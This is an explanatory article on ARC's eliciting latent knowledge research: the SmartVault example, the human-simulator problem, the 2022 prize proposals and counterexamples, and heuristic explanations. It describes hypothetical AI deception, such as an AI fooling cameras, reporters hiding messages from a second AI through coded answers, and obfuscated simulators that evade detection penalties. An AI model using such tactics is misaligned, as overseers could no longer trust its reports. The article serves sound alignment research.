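# What followed ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, and why so few experiments came of it

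## The problem ARC posed in 2021 and what it said about experiments

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) put the problem in its present form in December 2021. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) had introduced ARC that April as a non-profit working on intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Paul Christiano had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to *Paul Christiano*, his profile page on the site of MATS, a research training programme.

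Christiano wrote ARC's report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), with Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Mark Xu of ARC. They worked through nine training methods that might solve the problem and described a way each could fail. In *ARC's first technical report*, the note announcing the report, ARC called ELK central to alignment and said the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

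### The SmartVault

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the vault has too many intricate moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the action sequence whose predicted footage gets the highest rating from that model.

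Suppose the search finds two plans. In the first, a robber breaks in, the vault stops him, and the diamond stays on its pedestal. In the second, the robber puts a picture of the room in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond. The predicted footage shows a diamond on a pedestal in both cases, so people rate the plans equally, and their ratings don't steer the search toward the plan that keeps the diamond. If fooling the camera is easier than stopping the robber, the search will tend to find plans that fool the camera.

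More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might get round any set of sensors, and because they disliked the idea of people endlessly adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

The two plans differ, however, inside the predictor. It could not have forecast the footage correctly under the second plan without representing, in some form, the picture in front of the lens. ARC used "latent knowledge" to mean, roughly, information that a model has built up because it helps with prediction, but that appears nowhere in the output. Christiano's talk of the same title, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives the more everyday example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects in order to predict the next frame.

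### Two reporters with the same loss

The natural remedy is to ask the predictor what happened. ARC imagined doing this by adding a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, people would label only situations they fully understand, in which a weak AI runs the vault and tampers so clumsily that everybody can see what happened. ARC hoped that a reporter that answers correctly in these situations would still do so when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow its actions. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

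Whether the hope holds depends on what the reporter learns to do. To reason about a definite case, ARC assumed that the predictor and the human each think with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Given some observations, one can use the net to calculate how likely each value of a variable is. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

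A direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for it and outputs the human's category for that point. A human simulator takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor, applies the human's reasoning to them, and outputs what a person who had watched the footage would conclude.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
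|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Theft behind undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Training can use only the top two rows, since nobody can supply a trustworthy label for the bottom one. Write *y(x)* for the truth in situation *x* and *h(x)* for the human's label. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from *h(x)* on average across the labelled situations. The direct translator answers *y(x)* and the human simulator answers *h(x)*. People label only what they are sure of. If they are always right, *y(x)* = *h(x)* throughout the training set, so both reporters have the same loss and the data favour neither. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog account for general readers, compared the outcome to a coin flip.

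Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because training rewards the human simulator for reproducing them and penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this aside. They thought careful labelling could make errors very rare, and that the two would still score equally well even with perfect labels.

Four and a half years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, which is closer to current practice than the diamond, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, and is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. They proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes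 in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent.

The second theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it covers only training methods that are indifferent between equally capable agents. It does not cover methods that look inside the model or favour one kind of solution for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the part of the problem that ARC considered most important in 2021.

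### The builder-breaker game

The argument about the two reporters is one round of a game that ARC used as its research method. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, in this case a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter training should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the objection fails, the builder has to abandon the strategy and propose another.

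Under ARC's worst-case standard, the breaker needs only one plausible case, however unlikely. ARC acknowledged that real neural networks surely do not reason by tidy inference in a Bayes net. But a predictor could conceivably work that way, at least in part, so a strategy that fails for such a predictor does not meet the standard. ARC was this strict partly because a method that works on AI systems of about human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. It also thought the strict problem might be easier to work on, since researchers can reason quickly about simplified cases without waiting for experimental results.

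The breaker can win with an unlikely case, as long as it is a clear one. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model has the information to know it is wrong. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake counts. Somebody replacing the diamond atom by atom over many years does not, because people could argue over whether the original diamond is gone. ARC offered no formal definition of knowledge and argued that it did not yet need one, because every method it had tried failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. ARC also thought that answers to straightforward questions might be enough for safety, because people who can find out whether they are alive, well and not deceived can leave harder questions to their wiser future selves.

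A solution must also use only a little more computation than training the same AI without it, because developers under competitive pressure would otherwise skip it.

### Better data, and ontology identification

If the problem is that the labels reflect only what an onlooker would believe, one might collect them from someone who knows more. Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

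A human operator could run the vault and try to fool other people, then label the result. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while the onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the onlooker then gets the answer wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so the labels distinguish the two. The breaker replies with a reporter that does the best possible reasoning with human concepts, like an onlooker who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the direct translator on everything a human operator can devise, but it fails later, when the AI uses something no human knows, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

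AI assistants could instead teach people more, so that operators can devise and label harder cases. ARC considered schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, and assumed for the sake of argument that these schemes work. Its counterexample was that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small adjustments, might acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than anything resembling science. ARC compared a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does, which might take much more compute to train. If compute is limited, the predictor may still have knowledge that the assistants cannot teach.

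The most speculative proposal, "imitative generalization", replaces the teaching with a search. A computer looks for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the footage best, and people then adopt it. This would close the gap in knowledge. But the picture that predicts best may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could not use it to label anything except the footage.

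This leads to the sub-problem ARC cared about most, ontology identification, which means working out how the concepts in the model's picture of the world correspond to human ones. In the textbook illustration, humans think in solid objects and the AI thinks in atoms. ARC found that mismatch useful to think about but unlikely. It worried more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the model's reasoning match nothing that people would recognise as a concept. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group, had worked on ontology identification well before ARC, and ARC credited them. ARC could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, because a predictor might also contain learning or planning processes with their own hidden knowledge.

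### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Since data alone did not separate the two reporters, the authors turned to regularizers. A regularizer is an extra term in the training objective that penalises something other than wrong answers:

total loss = error on labelled questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. When two reporters make the same errors, training should settle on the one with the smaller penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

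Penalizing complexity looks promising because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human. The report illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Suppose people in this world recognise large moving objects without ever seeing the cells. A translator has to store the full cell pattern behind each object. As the objects get larger, these patterns can take more space than the people's rough rules about how objects behave, and the penalty then selects the human simulator instead of the translator.

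Penalising computation time rests on a similar intuition. The simulator has to reason out each answer, while the translator can look it up in work the predictor has already done. But searching ten trillion variables also takes a lot of computation, so the simulator is faster if the training questions require easy enough reasoning. ARC considered this failure less final than the others. A clever set of questions, hard to reason out but easy to look up, might give the translator a lasting advantage, and ARC left that possibility for further research.

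ARC also considered penalising a reporter that relies on the last stages of the predictor's computation, which contain the finished footage. The difficulty is that a robber might tamper with the camera before deciding whether to steal. What people will believe is then settled before what happens, so a bad reporter can also avoid relying on the last stages. ARC also considered penalising reporters that work equally well with many different predictors, as a human simulator would. A bad reporter can escape this penalty by memorising one predictor and giving nonsense answers for all the others, which is easy if that predictor has a short description.

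The most intricate penalty is for inconsistency between answers to different inputs. Suppose that some harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, is really a step towards corrupting the camera. After that action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really saving the diamond, while a human would assign 1% to each. The footage will show a safe diamond about half the time, and a human simulator attributes this footage to two causes that a human finds equally likely. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a real rescue in another 25%, but almost never both together, whereas unrelated events would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers don't have this pattern, so a check for strange correlations would penalize the simulator.

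A bad reporter might, however, learn to anticipate the checks and adjust its answers until they look consistent. It would have to predict where human expectations go wrong. It could do this with little computation, using a model only twice the size of the human's, even if the full predictor were a trillion times the size. Christiano and colleagues called their argument here "very far from watertight".

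Each of these failures is a hypothetical case, not a measured one, in which a method would go wrong for some predictor. The cases do not show how often training produces such a predictor, or which reporter a real network would learn under a given penalty.

### What the authors said about experiments

Christiano and colleagues knew that many machine learning researchers distrust theoretical work on alignment because it lacks feedback, and said they shared many of those concerns. They answered that the game does supply feedback, because a strategy or counterexample that nobody can make precise counts as a failure. They also said that one can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test a single one. Some of the problems they cared about were hard to study in 2021 because the models were too weak to show them. They feared there might be little time between experiments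 becoming straightforward and the world urgently needing a solution. They recommended the game to experimental researchers as well as theorists.

ARC also gave reasons to start experimenting in the same report. The introduction said that "Even some of the simplest approaches have not been thoroughly explored", and ARC expected such approaches to play a role in any practical attempt to align the AI systems of the time. A method that survived the game would be ready for testing, and experimenters would know what to measure if they knew where a method could break. The worst-case standard may have put people off, but ARC did not claim that experiments had to wait for a theoretical solution.

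The report comes closest to a plan in an appendix on practical approaches, which describes what ARC would do if it were given a powerful AI with far too little time to prepare. ARC would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised is probably not simulating a human, so ARC would believe it even if the others reported no tampering. Some reporters would learn from a small set of examples labelled with extreme care, and others from deliberately tricky cases. Where possible, ARC would keep some of the data from the predictor, so that it could not reliably infer what the human evaluators were able to detect. ARC thought this might well work for ontology identification in practice, but was pessimistic about large models that had learned to plan and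 optimise internally.

A footnote in that appendix begins, "If we had time we would also like to run experiments". It suggests comparing methods to see where each one works, and attacking particular proposals by training on weaker data and checking the result against better-informed overseers who had taken no part in the training. This design is workable and does not need a superhuman model, but ARC gave it no priority, budget or timetable.

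The three were hopeful about the theory, though their views differed. The only figures they gave were Christiano's: perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem. In the introduction they set a lower bar, saying they were "optimistic" about significant progress by the end of 2022, if not in solving the problem, then in understanding what makes it difficult, so a well-understood failure would count. ARC soon held a prize contest for new proposals from outsiders.

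### Activations, probes and AUROC

Testing the simple approaches on a real network required something to act as the reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the research group EleutherAI, says the usual way to find out what a model knows is some variation on asking it. The main alternative is to read the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A language model produces a long list of these numbers at each layer for each piece of text.

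A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training the probe sets these weights without changing the network.

Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a probe scores two true statements at 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones at 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a score above which a statement counts as true.

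A probe is about the simplest reporter possible, and ARC's problem applies to it unchanged. Christiano and colleagues noted that someone searching inside a network for "there is a diamond" might instead find "a human thinks there is a diamond". A probe for either property could reach an AUROC close to 1 on statements that people can label correctly. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs test cases where people would believe something false but the experimenter knows the truth.

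## The 2022 prize contest and how the report was received

In January 2022 ARC offered outsiders cash prizes for playing the builder in its game. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required entrants to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had published so far. The strategy did not have to solve ELK, and it earned at least $5,000 if the breaker would need to add something new to the test case to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entries closed on 15 February.

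The counterexamples ARC had already published ruled out many strategies. A strategy had to work even if the predictor's model of the world was arbitrarily larger than the human's, and even if the AI could swap the cameras and controls for a simulation that people found convincing. During the contest, ARC could also post a counterexample to a popular idea, and every later entry then had to handle it. ARC was most interested in penalties that depend on a model's internal structure.

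ARC said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, said that it existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Christiano and Xu, then ARC's only researchers, worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out by overestimating how much experience they needed. Karnofsky entered the contest himself, after 20 to 30 hours of work. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his entry would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible.

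In that first round, which covered entries up to 14 January, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Excluding honorable mentions, the average prize was about $7,800. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected.

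Entrants submitted written arguments, and ARC did not ask anyone to train a reporter. It wanted proposals precise enough that it could see how to implement them, and it advised anyone suggesting a penalty to check it against at least one imagined case. ARC responded to the entries with imagined cases of its own.

### Answers that help a second AI

Because a human simulator's answers depend only on the footage, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers also vary with the rest of the predictor's internal state. ARC already had a counterexample, a bad reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds a human would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers vary a great deal with that state but don't track what happened to the diamond.

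The most popular prize-winning approach was meant to exclude this random variation by rewarding only useful answers. ARC credited 18 people with versions of it. In the usual version, a second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and training rewards the reporter when the guesses are good. True answers should help, because the predictor's activations reflect its prediction of what will happen in the vault. Random answers also contain some information about the activations that produced them, but extracting it might take more computation than the second AI has.

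ARC's first counterexample was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. A reporter could send the second AI information through its choice of words without changing what its answers mean. It could also answer questions that humans can't settle with "yes" or "no" according to a code. Coded answers can carry more information than honest ones. If the true answer to a question is "no" nine times in ten, an honest answer conveys about half a bit on average, while a coded answer can convey a full bit. ARC thought channels like these were essentially always available, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that were vulnerable to them.

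Better entries removed the choice of wording, for example by allowing only a small set of answers, and required the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter can then no longer invent each answer separately. It has to hide its message in the choice of which possible world its answers describe, which may be computationally very hard. ARC replied that some facts are only loosely connected to everything else. One could avoid asking about extreme examples, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. But wherever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many things open, including whether any tampering took place, and the reporter can use these to encode its message. ARC regarded this as a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

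### Reporters that change their answers gradually

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that small changes in the world produce small changes in its answers. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half a second on the next, halving each time. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds and goes up entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, and the direct translator describes them in nearly the same way. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and a safe diamond on the tenth. A penalty on sudden changes of answer would therefore count against the human simulator.

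Applying the penalty requires a measure of how close two worlds are, and the obvious one is how close the predictor's activations are. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence barely changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning. The direct translator's answers therefore change sharply between close activations, and a human simulator's answers may well change more smoothly.

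One could train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but it is unclear whether a smooth representation always exists. The world itself also has sharp transitions. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC did not rule out a definition of continuity that would favour the direct translator, but neither ARC nor the entrants had found one.

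### Compressing what the reporter sees

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known only as P, proposed limiting what the reporter sees. A compressor turns the predictor's state into a much shorter summary, which must still contain enough information to answer a large set of questions. Another AI tries to reconstruct the footage from the summary, and training can penalise the compressor when that AI succeeds. If the summary contains the facts but not the footage, a reporter using it should find it easier to state the facts than to work out what a person watching the footage would believe.

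The counterexample moves the human simulation into the compressor. The compressor works out how likely a human would consider each combination of answers, given the footage. It then gives short codes to the likely combinations and long codes to the unlikely ones, the standard way to minimize average message length. The resulting summary reproduces the human's mistakes. It is shorter than any summary that would allow honest translation because it leaves out everything that means nothing to a human.

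ARC was less sure of this counterexample. The simplest version of the scheme has to go through every possible world, and even twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers. Approximations that take little compute exist in some settings, but it is a further pessimistic assumption that one always exists. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate humans in others. Of the three approaches, this one seems to have made the bad reporter's task hardest.

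### Human simulators in disguise

Other entrants tried to detect the human simulator directly. Because it contains a model of how people reason, it should be easy to convert into a program that predicts human behaviour in general. One could measure how much a reporter has to change before it can predict, say, what people answer when they are unsure, and penalise reporters that need little change.

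ARC answered with an obfuscated human simulator, which does the same job as a plain one but is too scrambled for anyone to adapt. Its extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would make a program's inner workings useless to anyone who holds a copy. ARC noted that cryptographers widely considered such obfuscation possible, though simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. Scrambling makes a program more complicated, but if simulating a human is far simpler and faster than direct translation, the scrambled simulator can still be the simpler and faster of the two. Unscrambling it might be harder than building a predictor of human behaviour from scratch, so having the reporter would not help anyone build one.

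The same reply defeated two proposals to penalise reporters that were easy to adapt to many different predictors. ARC had warned entrants about this pattern, in which the model learns exactly what the training rewards. A penalty on recognisable human simulators pushes training towards unrecognisable ones. How strongly gradient descent would push in that direction is an empirical question, but ARC did not need to answer it under the worst-case standard.

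Other entrants proposed training a sequence of reporters for increasingly capable predictors, allowing only a small change at each step. ARC related this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates. Its counterexample was a predictor that acquires a second, very different way of predicting, which has little weight at first. An honest reporter would suddenly need a second dictionary to translate the new part, and adding a human simulator for that part would be simpler. Experimenters could at least look for such abrupt changes in networks during training, which is harder to do for most of ARC's other cases.

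### What two of the winners did next

Marks won $20,000, the largest award of the first round. Marks was then a doctoral student in pure mathematics at Harvard, and joined a training programme for new alignment researchers in the summer of 2022, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*, a profile page. After finishing the doctorate in May 2023, Marks became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, according to *Samuel Marks*, a personal page. Marks now leads a team at Anthropic that tries to oversee AI systems by examining how they arrive at their behaviour. MATS's *Samuel Marks* lists among the team's problems detecting when language models are lying, including when this isn't obvious from inputs and outputs alone. This is close to the problem ARC posed.

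Jacob Hilton won $10,000 in the same round and another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. Hilton, a set theorist by training, had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback and on interpretability, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. The subject was not new to Hilton, who posted *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* in the same month. Hilton later joined ARC and served as its executive director, a post Christiano now holds. ARC still lists Hilton among its five full-time researchers. Hilton is the kind of recruit Karnofsky had in mind, though an interest in the problem that predated the contest may have mattered more than the prize.

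### Enthusiasm and confusion

One contest participant, who had moved to Berkeley shortly before entering, later recalled that ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among AI safety researchers there for a few weeks. The participant described weekend retreats about the problem and people trading training strategies over lunch and dinner. The participant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500, and thought it gave many junior researchers a first chance to find out whether theoretical alignment work suited them. The participant also persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend later took up a research residency at Anthropic.

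The same participant thought that ARC had not explained how ELK fitted into a wider plan. People asked whether it was the whole alignment problem, how to get a powerful predictor that had not already taken over, and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent. In reply to a similar question, Christiano said that ARC hoped to train AI systems to propose actions that people like. When people know everything the AI knows, this is ordinary training from human feedback. When they don't, ELK would supply the missing facts so that they could judge an action's consequences.

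The participant was also unconvinced by the worst-case standard. They thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of disaster than to discard each one at the first counterexample, and they objected that ARC had not said what would make it change its approach. Xu had partly answered that objection in April 2022, in a status report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. After about nine months, ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not found a fundamental obstacle. Xu put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three, and did not expect ARC to relax the problem unless it found a basic reason the original was impossible or went a long time without tangible progress.

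A harsher critic called the exercise "ELK shaving", after "yak shaving", programmers' slang for an endless series of small preliminary tasks. The critic asked how trusting the reporter differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people in the first place. That is a fair question, but it is the one ARC had started from. The critic also argued that a sufficiently smart AI can do whatever it likes, regardless of clever constraints. A defender replied that the causal diagrams were only there to make the idea concrete, and that much of the report covered simple strategies and why they fail. The defender also saw ELK as an attempt to get past the limits of methods such as debate.

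### Soares's criticism and Christiano's replies

Nate Soares of MIRI published a more fundamental criticism in July 2022, in a survey of alignment plans that Soares thought missed the hard part of the problem. Soares expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. The survey criticised a plan to train a reporter alongside a growing AI and use the reporter's answers to correct bad behaviour early. Because Christiano was on holiday, Soares had pieced this plan together from conversations with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and warned readers that the summary might be wrong.

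Soares raised two problems. The first was that the AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as human technology developed through culture rather than genes, so further training might not correct the AI quickly. The second was that the AI's concepts might become too advanced for the reporter to interpret. Soares compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. Researchers might decode the visual cortex and believe they understand the animal, but its descendants would later invent language and start to think about topology. If the reporter did keep up, it would probably have to be very capable itself, so people would face the same problem of keeping it honest.

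Christiano replied that the argument was too vague to use. ARC welcomed examples of ways an AI might think that would make ELK difficult, but Soares had not described any particular computation that a reporter would fail to follow. Christiano went through some candidates, including an AI that searches for good plans internally and one that redesigns its own way of thinking. He considered some of these real problems but none fatal. On the second point, he said that ARC wanted to update the reporter at every small step of training, so that the task each time would be to get from one good reporter to the next, rather than have a separate AI decode a fully trained one from outside.

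Another participant in the discussion objected that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hardest part, in which case ARC's method would miss it. Christiano answered with an analogy from cryptography, where someone who sees that an attacker can intercept messages should fix that weakness, even though security is hard for many other reasons. He agreed that several concrete failures may share a deeper cause, but thought researchers need the examples to find it.

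Christiano's complaint is fair when applied to Soares's text, which forecasts the sharp left turn using analogies but gives no worked case. But Christiano doesn't show in his reply that a reporter could keep up with a rapidly changing AI. ARC had no strategy that survived even its own, more modest counterexamples, and the step-by-step update assumes there is already a good reporter. Christiano said that ARC was by then trying to write down algorithms for ELK based on what it called heuristic arguments, and then looking for cases in which the algorithms would do the wrong thing.

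## ARC's turn to heuristic explanations, 2022 to 2024

By late 2022 ARC had stopped looking for a penalty that would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. That November, Christiano wrote in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* that ARC was now working almost entirely on the idea its 2021 report had ranked highest, examining why the predictor's forecasts are so consistent.

When the SmartVault works normally, millions of pixels in the forecast footage form the image of a diamond, several cameras show it from matching angles, and it looks the same from one moment to the next. One explanation for this pattern is that training made the predictor match the world, where diamonds tend to stay where they are. Christiano wanted to explain, in terms of the network alone, why these weights produce this pattern when applied to these inputs.

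Suppose the usual explanation for the diamond's stable image is that the cameras pick up light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The atoms have changed, so the explanation no longer applies. The image stays the same only because the robber made the fake reflect light in the same way. Nobody can detect the swap from the footage, but comparing the predictor's computation with the usual explanation might reveal it.

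ARC's first version of this idea was another penalty, which would have selected the simplest explanation of the normal footage in the hope that it would leave out tampering. ARC judged in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, also from late 2022, that this worked better than its other penalties, but not always. It decided instead to check directly whether an explanation covers each new case, which required a precise definition of "explanation".

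### The presumption of independence

A proof would be the strictest explanation of why a complex network behaves as it does, but ARC did not expect anyone to find one. It turned to a looser kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use informally.

Suppose a control panel has two warning lamps, each lit 10% of the time. With no other information, a sensible guess is that both are lit 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Then someone points out a faulty circuit that lights both lamps together 5% of the time. Each lamp must then be lit for 5% ÷ 95% ≈ 5.3% of the remaining time. If the lamps are otherwise unrelated, both are lit 5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% ≈ 5.3% of the time. Finding another connection could change this estimate again.

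Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, wrote the default guess as

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*]

where E stands for the average value. The guess holds until an argument shows how *X* and *Y* are related. The idea was not new, and they credited the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in almost the same form. Their open problem was to turn it into a precise procedure, which ARC described as "currently central to our approach" to ELK. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), found little earlier work on formalizing such reasoning.

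The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold for about one number in (ln *N*)², which gives roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Accounting for known connections raises the estimate by about 30%, mainly because *x* + 2 is always odd when *x* is an odd prime. The same reasoning at first predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one number in each such pair is even, so the corrected estimate is zero.

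Revisions to an estimate can be drastic. When Christiano and colleagues applied the method to Fermat's last theorem, it gave a probability of 1 that some cube is the sum of two smaller cubes, though no such cube exists. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0 once this connection between solutions is pointed out.

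### From an explanation to an answer

ARC showed how this could help with ELK using Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells from its 2021 report. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across empty space. Two sensors, A and B, lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

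Some scientists see only these readings. They suspect that an object travels from A to B, but they know nothing about cells. They train a model that reproduces the readings, and the model happens to do so by simulating the grid. They want to know which pairs of firings the object caused. ARC's procedure has three steps:

1. Explain why the pattern is common in the model's output. The random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider in any given place. If its path is clear, the glider sets off A and then B 100 steps later. This raises the predicted rate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is still below the true rate but explains much of the excess.
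2. For a new pair of firings, check in the model's computation whether the events in the explanation occurred. Did the five cells appear, and was their path clear?
3. If both happened, attribute the firings to a glider. Otherwise, treat them as a coincidence or as the work of something else, such as a machine built to imitate a glider.

In the SmartVault example, people would collect cases in which they are sure the diamond is safe, find out why the predictor forecasts normal footage in those cases, and check whether the same reason explains its forecast for each new plan. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection. It treats "the diamond is in the vault" as whatever inside the predictor normally makes the footage show a diamond, so nobody has to translate between the predictor's concepts and human ones.

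The glider example is easy because the explanation is a short list of events, and one can look up whether each happened. ARC was not sure what it would mean for a more general explanation to cover a single case. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC expected significant progress within six months both on this question and on defining explanations, but it had no comparable reason to think anyone could find the explanations.

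### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a mathematical statement is valid. ARC wanted a counterpart for uncertain arguments, which it called a heuristic estimator. This program takes a mathematical expression *Y* and a set of arguments Π, and outputs a best guess at the value of *Y*, written G(*Y* | Π). Like a verifier, it evaluates arguments but does not come up with them. It differs in that it always gives an answer and can combine one person's argument for raising the estimate with another's for lowering it.

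Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that it should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a plain number is that number.
- **Linearity.** G(*aX* + *bY* | Π) = *a* G(*X* | Π) + *b* G(*Y* | Π).
- **Respect for proofs.** If there is a proof that *X* is not negative, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of *X* at zero or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** Adding one does not change the estimate.
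- **Order and repetition.** Neither makes any difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** G(*XY* | Π) = G(*X* | Π) × G(*Y* | Π), unless Π contains a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all of these properties, modest as they look. A simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best bounds that anyone has proved. Suppose *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, but too complicated for anyone to prove more than that. Exactly one of the four combinations of values must hold, so the estimates for the four should add up to 1, but the midpoint rule gives each combination ½, for a total of 2.

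ARC's best attempt was cumulant propagation, which works through a calculation one step at a time. It tracks averages, covariances (which measure how strongly two quantities vary together), and similar measures for larger groups of quantities, and it treats any measure it does not track as zero. The method has every property on the list except respect for proofs.

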